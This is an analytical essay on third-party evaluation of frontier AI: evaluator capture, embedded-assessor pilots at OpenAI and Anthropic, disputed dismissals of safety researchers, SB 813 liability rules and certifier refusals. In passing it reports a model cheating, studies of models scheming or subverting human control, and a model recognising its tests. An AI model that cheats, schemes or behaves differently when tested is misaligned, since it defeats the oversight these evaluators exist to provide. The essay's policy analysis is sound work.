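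### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

The Boeing 737 MAX's inspectors depended more closely on the company, because the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Delegation is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. But an employee who holds up an aircraft has to answer to managers who want to deliver it. If those managers can promote, reassign or overrule the inspector, the company doesn't need to shop for a lenient one.

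None of Gujarat's changes would work here unless the government first took inspection away from the developer's own staff. Embedded assessors are meant to know what an employee knows while remaining as free as an outsider. Their freedom in practice depends on their other ties to the developer.

### Dependence on access

METR has largely avoided the problem of payment. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. The same page lists its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public.

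METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by NPR, that working with non-public models and using companies' products without paying the full cost "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". B in the formula above need not be money, because an evaluator whose reputation and research depend on seeing the newest models loses a great deal if a developer stops inviting it.

There is no public evidence that METR has softened a finding for this reason, and some evidence that it hasn't. It publicised GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and its investigation with Redwood Research revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI needed outside help after that attack and so had something to gain from cooperating, which makes METR's independence harder to judge from that case.

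Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and supply devices and workspace. They plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to allow for the second. As a partial safeguard, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused.

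An inspector's other business with the company it inspects can create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation itself. In mid-September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide its first embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. An evaluator at Accenture who embarrassed Anthropic might put that business at risk, even if Anthropic had no influence over the evaluator's own pay.

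### Staff and shared beliefs

The people who can inspect frontier models mostly come from the same small community as the people who build them. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that inspectors need real expertise and so will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they inspect.

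A developer may also try to buy the inspector. Thezvi relays a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is another of OpenAI's four assessors. If the report is accurate, Goodfire has shown some independence, but the prospect of a purchase could still influence an evaluator's judgment long before anyone makes an offer.

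Friendship and job prospects give an inspector a motive to be lenient. Shared beliefs are harder to detect, because the inspector sincerely agrees with the company. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot remain impartial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI to test training methods intended to stop models from scheming. Apollo will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. The earlier work should help Apollo know where to look, but if the two teams came to share a mistaken assumption about what scheming looks like, Apollo could miss the same signs as OpenAI.

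In Gujarat, new incentives were enough to make auditors honest. This suggests that better incentives could help where inspectors know the truth and misreport it, or don't bother to find out. They would do less for an evaluator who believed a flawed test was sound.

### Who decides what the public learns

According to an opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic's Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company they evaluate, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The columnist thinks both companies nevertheless want to limit what the public learns.

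The terms of OpenAI's pilot are more restrictive than either statement of principle. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will send its complete findings, including those results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

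In a statement that thezvi quotes, Apollo says it also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a safeguard had been off for a week, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it, and Apollo would need to find records that proved it before publishing. Apollo could still say publicly that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions. It could do the same if OpenAI removed evidence from Apollo's reports. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not how serious it was.

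Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism carefully, but the assessors' own descriptions support its factual claims. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, and an overheard remark may be wrong.

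The columnist in the Financial Express suggests a fairer arrangement in which the company could correct errors and point out security risks, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and a note of any material disagreement. OpenAI's pilot already lets assessors disclose much of this, but it gives no outside reviewer the power to settle a dispute over redactions. Transluce can take such a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both are part of the organisation Transluce is assessing.

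### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

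According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

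OpenAI rejects their account. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

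The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has given few details, as employers usually do in personnel matters, and the former employees have an interest in defending their reputations. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. An engineer who doesn't know exactly why OpenAI dismissed the three can't judge how much is safe to tell METR. The three wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

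Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks. The assessors it announced in November included METR, though with less access than METR had proposed. OpenAI and the assessors have published summaries of their terms but apparently not the contracts, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses limit what assessors may say, or what happens if OpenAI ends an assessment early.

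### What the proposed remedies would change

Anthropic has proposed several protections against capture in its June framework for governments. Evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment ties. Government money or a common industry fund could pay for their work, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. The central payment in Gujarat was similar and is good evidence for pooled funding. But pooling would change little for METR, which depends on developers for access, so a law to protect METR would have to guarantee access as well as money.

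Anthropic also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment prevents evaluator shopping, but its effect depends on how many evaluators are qualified. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations. If only two of them could test Tern for dangerous biological knowledge, the developer would still have a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the one it preferred. The developer would also need to lose any power to reject individual inspectors. OpenAI has that power over Transluce's staff, whom it may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

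To rate evaluators, an agency needs a way to measure the quality of their work. The Gujarat researchers could score an auditor by sending someone else to take the same reading 10 days later. An agency could similarly have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of an AI model. This would expose careless or invented results, but it would not show whether the first evaluator had chosen the right tests or whether a judgment about a rare catastrophe was correct. Anthropic proposes rating evaluators partly on the rigour of their public reasoning, which is sensible, but an agency would need its own experts to tell rigorous reasoning from persuasive writing.

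Evaluators who hope to work for a company may be tempted to go easy on it. Cooling-off periods address this by barring them from joining the company soon after inspecting it. OpenAI has included such periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. A long ban would weaken the temptation but could also drive scarce experts out of evaluation, because few other employers need their skills. Compensating evaluators during the ban would make it easier to accept, and a pooled fund could pay the compensation.

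California's ban on fees that depend on the result is a more limited remedy. It stops developers from paying only for a pass, but they can still hire someone else the next year, which can also give an inspector a reason to pass them. SB 813 also lets IVOs charge "reasonable market rates", according to the text on GovBuddy. Such rates don't guarantee good work, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for a proper audit. The state must also consider whether an IVO is free of the company's control, so the safeguard will depend largely on how closely officials check.

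The financial industry has tried similar measures. In 2002, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies but did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required companies to pay credit rating agencies upfront. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Legislators who copied the Gujarat experiment for AI would be trying something that regulators of much older industries had not done.

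### Freedman's market and Scholl's objection

Freedman wants to separate the technical questions from the political ones, which he argues would "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices that belong to politics. As Scholl describes it, Freedman's proposal resembles Hadfield and Clark's market in licensed regulators, except that developers choose whether to take part and the only real penalty an IVO can impose is to drop the developer as a client. Freedman's argument deserves to be taken seriously after the June directive against Anthropic.

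Scholl doubts that the facts would be insulated from politics, since the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of it. His main objection is that IVOs competing for developers' business would do the minimum the government required, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Companies buying AI might not object, because much of the risk falls on other people. Whereas someone buying a house wants strict fire codes, these companies might take a lenient IVO as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

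He also doubts that the threat of punishment would restrain the IVOs. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. An AI agency could be similarly reluctant to revoke the licence of one of three IVOs able to inspect frontier models, because the other two might be unable to take on the extra work.

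Scholl believes that assigning IVOs at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods, but this seems too pessimistic. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, even though they could not choose their clients, and in the second year they earned more by being accurate. AI evaluators could likewise compete for an agency's approval instead of a developer's, earning a place on the agency's list or a higher fee by finding dangers that others had missed. That would answer much of Scholl's objection, but it would give up part of what Freedman wants, because officials would decide which evaluators were good. A lottery among qualified evaluators would at least make it harder for those officials to send a hostile inspector to a developer they disliked.

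### Whether a veto makes capture more likely

A veto gives the developer more reason to influence the certifier, because a refusal costs the developer more. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. The certifier's expected loss from passing an unsafe Tern is then $10 million, more than the $5 million of business it would keep, so it stays honest. If certification is optional, a failed inspection might cost the developer $3 million in lost customers. Even if the developer offered the certifier all $3 million, perhaps as a consulting contract, the certifier would gain only $8 million, which is still less than its expected loss.

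Suppose a refusal keeps Tern off the market for six months and costs the developer $300 million. The developer could offer the certifier many times the certifier's expected loss and still come out ahead. At the same chance of exposure, every such bargain would be unprofitable only if the certifier lost $1.5 billion when caught, which is probably more than any AI evaluator is worth. Fines on the certifier could not deter this by themselves. The law would have to punish the developer too, and prevent it from making the offer by controlling who chooses and pays the inspector and banning other business between them.

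A certifier with a veto could also abuse its position. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor may be able to charge a plant whatever the plant would pay to avoid a bad report. Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee removes much of this opportunity, along with the plant's opportunity to shop for a lenient one.

However, a veto would reverse the dependence that troubles METR and Transluce, because OpenAI would have to provide the access they asked for or delay its release. A veto is probably the strongest remedy for an inspector's dependence on the company for access, and pooled funding or cooling-off periods would not replace it.

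No known study compares capture between inspectors with a veto and those without one. The Gujarat audits are the nearest evidence, because a bad report there could lead to a plant's closure, even though the auditor could not order it. Auditors falsified their reports when the plants hired them and reported much more honestly when the plants did not. This suggests that inspectors with a veto can stay honest if someone other than the developer selects, pays and checks them. If the developer keeps control of these functions, a veto would probably make capture worse.

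## Who is liable when a certified system causes harm

Suppose a certifier passes Tern, and criminals then use it to shut down a power company's network. The power company sues Tern's developer. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the power company would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. The certificate could affect the lawsuit in four ways.

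| Legal effect | What happens to the power company's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | It fails once the developer shows that Tern was certified, even if the developer was careless | SB 813 in March 2025, except for intentional misconduct |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the power company brings evidence to the contrary | SB 813 in May 2025 |
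| Evidence | The court weighs the certificate along with everything else | SB 813 as enacted |
| No effect | The certificate makes no difference | A rule that developers pay for all harm from their models, however careful they were |

Immunity and the presumption are both safe harbours, legal rules that shield a party from liability if it met a stated condition.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended California's SB 813 into a plan for private certifiers, the forerunners of today's IVOs. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an "affirmative defense", which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". A defendant has to raise and prove such a defence, but it can defeat a claim even if the accusations are true.

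The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces in its Digital Democracy database, called the defence civil immunity. The March text didn't limit the defence to developers, so a hospital that used a certified system carelessly might have claimed it too. Opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, and the California Chamber of Commerce. The analysis also said that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

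In May 2025, McNerney replaced the defence with a much weaker provision, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and the power company could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption might have mattered more before trial, when the company had to decide whether to sue without seeing the developer's internal records. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff warned that it could lead to more lawsuits and more complex ones, and the committee held the bill back that month.

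McNerney removed the presumption in January 2026, and the Senate passed the bill 31 to 7. A Senate Rules Committee floor analysis from that month lists opponents with quite different interests, including the Consumer Attorneys, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group. TechNet complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives", a natural objection once certification no longer protects anyone in court. The amendments don't show which objection persuaded McNerney to drop the presumption.

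An Assembly committee added the phrase "relevant to, but not conclusive of" in July. The July version applied it to an audit performed "on the system or model". The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, omits "on the system or model" and requires only that the audit followed a standard identified under the law. Tern's developer might therefore rely on an audit of its internal procedures even if the auditor never tested Tern.

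The clause also mentions only that an audit took place, not its result. A bad result would probably be admissible under the ordinary rules of evidence and could help the power company show that the developer knew about a problem.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the bill to the end, objected that courts would give weight to undefined standards and that voluntary audits could become expected in practice. This is plausible because the power company's lawyer could ask a jury why Tern's developer had skipped an audit that its rivals had undergone. The law gives developers some protection by stating that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

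### Federal approval and state lawsuits

In its June framework for governments, Anthropic recommends that compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. A court could still treat compliance as evidence, so the result could be close to California's enacted rule. The recommendation is more credible because Anthropic would itself benefit from the protection it argues against.

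The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say its override of state audit and reporting rules would create a uniform national standard. Their announcement, the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention a safe harbour or private lawsuits. Overriding a state's audit rules would not by itself prevent the power company from suing for negligence. A developer could still argue that a negligence verdict would in effect impose a state safety rule, and that federal law forbids this.

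The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, but the FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. Eight of the nine justices held that this ruled out the Riegels' claims. Patients may still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

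Federal approval doesn't always block claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared after a lighter review, which took about 20 hours and mainly compared the device with older ones. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a claim over the warnings on an FDA-approved drug because Congress had passed no comparable statute for prescription drugs.

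These cases suggest that Congress could protect developers from liability if their models had passed a thorough federal review, but that it should do so explicitly. They provide much less support for protecting developers whose safety frameworks have only been audited by a private IVO, since no federal agency would have approved the model's design. Anthropic's framework would rule out the argument for protection by stating that federal law does not displace state claims of this kind.

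Federal approval that protects a developer from lawsuits can also leave victims uncompensated. The US government is generally immune from lawsuits over decisions left to its officials' judgment. If approval barred the power company from suing the developer, the company usually couldn't sue the agency either and would have to bear the loss itself.

### Whether a certificate makes developers less careful

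Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Tern will cause $1 billion in harm, and that $6 million of extra care would halve that chance. A developer that has to pay for any harm would take the care, because it reduces expected damages by $10 million. If a certificate halves the developer's chance of being held liable, the same care saves it only $5 million, which is less than the care costs, so it does not take it. The developer then spends $6 million less on care, and other people face $10 million more in expected harm.

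In general, the developer takes the extra care if

λ · (p₀ − p₁) · H > c,

where λ is the chance that a court holds it liable if harm occurs, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the care, H is the harm, and c is the cost of the care. In this example, λ must be above 60 per cent.

The danger is smaller if courts hold only careless developers liable and can reliably identify them. A developer that takes the extra care then pays $6 million and no damages. One that doesn't faces $20 million in expected damages, or $10 million if a certificate halves its chance of being held liable. Taking care is cheaper in both cases, and would stop being so only if the certificate cut that chance to below 30 per cent of its original level. Immunity would certainly do that, while a presumption that evidence can overcome might not. But there is no agreed standard of care for frontier AI yet, so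 courts will often find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Supporters of a safe harbour reply that the certifier can make the extra care a condition of the certificate. Under the rule that a developer pays for any harm, taking the care costs it $6 million and leaves $10 million in expected damages, $16 million in total. The certificate lowers that total to $11 million, so the developer applies and takes the care. Victims can expect $5 million less in compensation, but harm is no more likely than under full liability.

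The liability shield can even improve safety when a developer has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. For example, a developer with $500 million in assets and no certificate faces $10 million in expected damages if it skips precautions. Taking them would cost $11 million, with $6 million for the precautions and $5 million in expected damages, so the developer skips them. A certificate that requires the precautions and halves the developer's chance of being held liable lowers that total to $8.5 million, so the developer takes them.

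This works only for precautions that the certifier knows to require and can verify. If Tern's engineers suspect a danger that no certifier has thought of, the prospect of a lawsuit gives Tern a reason to investigate, and a safe harbour weakens that reason. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the protection to dangers that the certifier tested for, and by withdrawing it from developers that concealed relevant information.

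The other argument for a safe harbour is that certainty encourages companies to take part. The 2025 versions of SB 813 declared that reducing litigation risk encourages investment and promotes heightened care. Under the enacted law, a developer that volunteers for an audit gets only evidence in its favour, and the audit may also produce a report that its opponents can use. Fathom expects companies to volunteer anyway because it thinks verification will give them a market advantage. It is too early to know whether they will, since California doesn't have to publish its criteria for IVOs until 2028. This argument for a safe harbour applies only to voluntary schemes, because developers that could not release a model without a certificate would need no reward for applying.

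### When people sue the certifier

The power company might also sue the certifier if it had missed an obvious danger in Tern. The two have no contract, so a court would have to accept that a certifier owes a duty of care to strangers. A California appeals court did so in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. SB 813 doesn't say whether an IVO can be liable to people harmed by a system it has assessed.

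The best-known lawsuits against a certifier concern breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP went out of business after French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and patients around the world sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

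One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and had never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices. But they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, and left it to each country's law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them. In June 2017, Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no warning signs that should have prompted TÜV to do more.

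French courts have been harder on TÜV. In January 2017, a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay €60 million to 20,000 women. In October 2018, France's highest civil court overturned an earlier appeal decision in TÜV's favour and sent that case to Paris. The Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, in a case brought by more than 2,500 women.

These cases show that a certifier can be liable to people who never dealt with it, and that courts in different countries can judge much the same inspections differently. An AI certifier working across Europe would have trouble predicting what duties it owed to whom. But the Schmitt ruling interprets medical device law and does not bind a court applying the AI Act, and Tern would not go before a notified body. PIP also deceived TÜV about a material that a laboratory could have identified, whereas an AI certifier may miss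 a danger because nobody knows how to test for it, which would be harder to call negligent.

The Schmitt ruling also gives certifiers an incentive to ask few questions, because their duties increase when they come across a warning sign. A court can counter this by asking what a competent certifier would have noticed. Legislators can also specify how thorough inspections must be, as the EU did in 2017 when it required notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI law could similarly set minimum levels of model access and testing time.

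### What the deployer answers for

A certificate is weak evidence of how carefully a hospital uses a system. The mining district hospital's own trial showed that the cancer detector often mistook patients' lung scars for tumours. If the hospital had then sent those patients for biopsies without further checks, it could hardly have relied on a certificate based mostly on other patients. If the detector missed tumours because of a hidden flaw in Tern, the developer would be the more natural defendant, unless the hospital had ignored signs of the problem.

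Often the developer and the deployer will both be at fault. Suppose a missed tumour causes a patient $2 million in losses, and a jury finds the hospital 60 per cent responsible and Tern's developer 40 per cent. If certification gives the developer immunity, someone else has to bear its $800,000 share. Depending on the law, this may be the patient or the hospital, which could not have found the flaw. Immunity can therefore put pressure on the deployer to be careful about things that only the developer controls.

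Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital may also cite an audit under SB 813, because the clause covers the use of a system as well as its development. The EU goes further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, so a hospital that retrained Tern on its own scans could take on some of the developer's liability.

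The hospital's contract with the developer may require the developer to cover the hospital's losses, or it may limit what the hospital can recover to the fees it has paid. A large hospital group can negotiate these terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard ones. The patient never agreed to the contract, so they can normally still sue either company.

### What insurers can contribute

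An insurer can use a certificate even if the law gives it no special effect. Suppose Tern's developer insures itself for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $20 million without the extra care and $10 million with it. If the insurer can't tell whether the developer took the extra care, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer has no financial reason to spend the $6 million. A certificate verifying the extra care lets the insurer charge a lower premium. Pillsbury advised companies in 2025 to consider certification when structuring their insurance.

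Insurance cannot restore the incentive to take care if the certificate also halves the developer's chance of being held liable. The premium falls to $10 million without care and $5 million with it, so taking care saves the developer only $5 million. An insurer covers the damages its client would have to pay, so it has no reason to consider harm for which nobody can sue.

Insurers also make good customers for a certifier because they lose money if it approves a dangerous product. American fire insurers helped finance Underwriters Laboratories, which was founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. If insurers paid for AI inspections, a lenient certifier would be less attractive, at least while the insurers were covering large losses. But fire insurers could learn from thousands of fires, whereas frontier AI has had few insured disasters. One flaw in a widely used model could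 also cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

Insurance may also not cover some of the people harmed. PIP had liability insurance, but only for harm that occurred in France. In 2020, the Court of Justice held that a German patient could not use the EU's ban on nationality discrimination to override that limit. Suing TÜV therefore mattered more to foreign patients. A law could require AI developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance covering anyone their models injure. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, although the law limits their total liability.

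Certifiers need insurance as well. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry it unless a member state takes on the liability. Without insurance, Tern's certifier, a firm with a few dozen employees, could lose its case against the power company and have almost nothing to pay with.

### Certifiers that refuse too much

Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but it can also make them too cautious. In another invented case, a certifier would have to pay $100 million if Tern caused $1 billion in harm. After testing Tern, it puts the chance of that harm at 0.5 per cent. Approving Tern would cost the certifier $500,000 in expected damages, while refusing would cost it nothing because it receives its fee either way. If Tern would bring its users $50 million in benefits, release is clearly worthwhile, since the expected harm is only $5 million, but the certifier still does better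 by refusing.

The hope of repeat business gives the certifier a reason to approve, which offsets its fear of lawsuits. If a refusal would cost it $5 million in future fees, it approves Tern as long as the chance of harm is below 5 per cent. In this example, that is also the point at which the expected harm equals the benefits, but there is no reason to expect real fees and damages to balance in this way. Assigning certifiers at random would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also remove the incentive to approve and leave the fear of lawsuits unopposed.

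Early versions of SB 813 had a similar imbalance. They let the state revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm, but included no comparable penalty for wrongly refusing to certify a safe one. The enacted law dropped that ground for revocation.

Allowing developers to sue for wrongful refusals would create the opposite problem. If a six-month delay cost Tern's developer $300 million, the certifier would have three times as much to lose from a wrongful refusal as from a false clearance, and a developer would be much more likely to sue than scattered victims would be. An appeal to a second certifier or a court, with a deadline, would give the developer a remedy without the threat of a lawsuit against the certifier. The appeal would need safeguards to keep it from becoming another form of evaluator shopping.

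Making certifiers liable only for careless inspections would help more, because a certifier that had run all the required tests properly would have little to fear from approving a model that passed. That protection depends on the law clearly defining a proper inspection. Without an agreed list of tests for frontier models, a certifier can't know what a court will later consider careless, so refusal remains the safest choice. Having a second evaluator retest some refused models would reveal refusals based on faulty work, but that evaluator might also refuse a safe model for fear of the same lawsuits.

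## When an outside refusal meets a framework that leaves the decision to the developer

A certifier may refuse to certify Tern even though the developer's safety framework leaves the release decision to the company's own executives. Which decision stands then depends on whether the certifier's role is based on company policy, a contract or a statute.

| Conflict | Company policy alone | Contract | Statute |
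|---|---|---|---|
| The certifier refuses, and the developer wants to release | Developer | Certifier, if its approval is a condition of release, though the developer may prefer to pay damages | Certifier, if the law makes its approval a condition of release, subject to appeals and exemptions |
| The certifier approves, and the developer holds back | Developer | Developer, though it may owe customers compensation for the delay | Developer, unless a law lets the government compel supply |
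| The developer has followed its framework, but the reviewer thinks the framework inadequate | Developer | Developer, if it promised only to follow its framework; reviewer, if the contract gives it the last word on the standard | Developer, if the law only requires it to follow its framework; otherwise whoever the law says may judge adequacy |

### The certifier refuses

Under company policy alone, the developer can release Tern over the certifier's objection, and the certifier can at most publish its reasons. Rodriguez (2026) describes a similar case in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. She says testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The testers reported an inconclusive result rather than a refusal, but OpenAI's framework would not have made a refusal binding.

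Suppose Tern's developer has instead signed a contract with the certifier that bars it from releasing Tern without the certifier's approval. The certifier could ask a court to stop the release, but courts often award money instead. If the contract set damages at $10 million and a six-month delay would cost $300 million, the developer would lose less money by breaking the contract. The people Tern might harm usually couldn't enforce a contract they hadn't signed. The certifier could also waive the approval requirement.

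If a statute forbids release without a certificate, the developer's framework cannot override the refusal. The framework can only add stricter conditions.

### The certifier approves and the developer holds back

A certificate normally permits a release without requiring it, so the developer can still decide not to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal deployment and again before it reaches outsiders. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if a certifier had certified it.

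The developer may also have newer evidence than the certifier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts staff to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A certifier that finished its tests a week earlier would not know about such an alert.

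A customer waiting for Tern might claim compensation for late delivery, so a careful developer would reserve the right to delay for safety reasons. A government might also try to force the developer to supply the system, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. A certification law should therefore state that a certificate does not require the developer to release the system.

The framework should also require the developer to tell the certifier why it held back a release. If the developer found a danger that the certifier's tests missed, the certifier might otherwise approve a rival's model with the same fault.

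### Following the rules and having good rules

The third conflict is about the framework itself. Suppose the framework requires Tern's developer to spend 100 hours attacking Tern's safeguards, and allows the developer to release Tern if the safeguards block at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer completes the testing, and the safeguards block 92 per cent.

The developer followed its framework, so it can pass a compliance review. It could still fail an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework makes Tern safe enough. If each rephrased request has an independent 8 per cent chance of getting through, a criminal who tries ten times has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

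*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines the first kind of review. It expects such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create information security risks and perhaps harm the company's reputation. It suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each of six practical questions: who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what becomes public, when the review takes place, and how the findings should guide development and deployment. A developer could choose the comprehensive approach to the first five and still leave the reviewer with no influence over release.

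Anthropic limits its roughly annual third-party review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its external reviews of Risk Reports come closer to an adequacy review, because the reviewers assess the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce risk further. The reviewers can't make Anthropic adopt their recommendations.

Embedded evaluators could do both kinds of review. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He also wants them to help assess whether models and training processes are safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. If METR finds Anthropic's rules inadequate, it can tell the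 public, but Anthropic can still keep the rules.

Vague rules make it hard to separate checking compliance from judging adequacy. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the standard for models at the High level "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. A compliance reviewer must either accept OpenAI's interpretation of "sufficiently" or judge what would be adequate.

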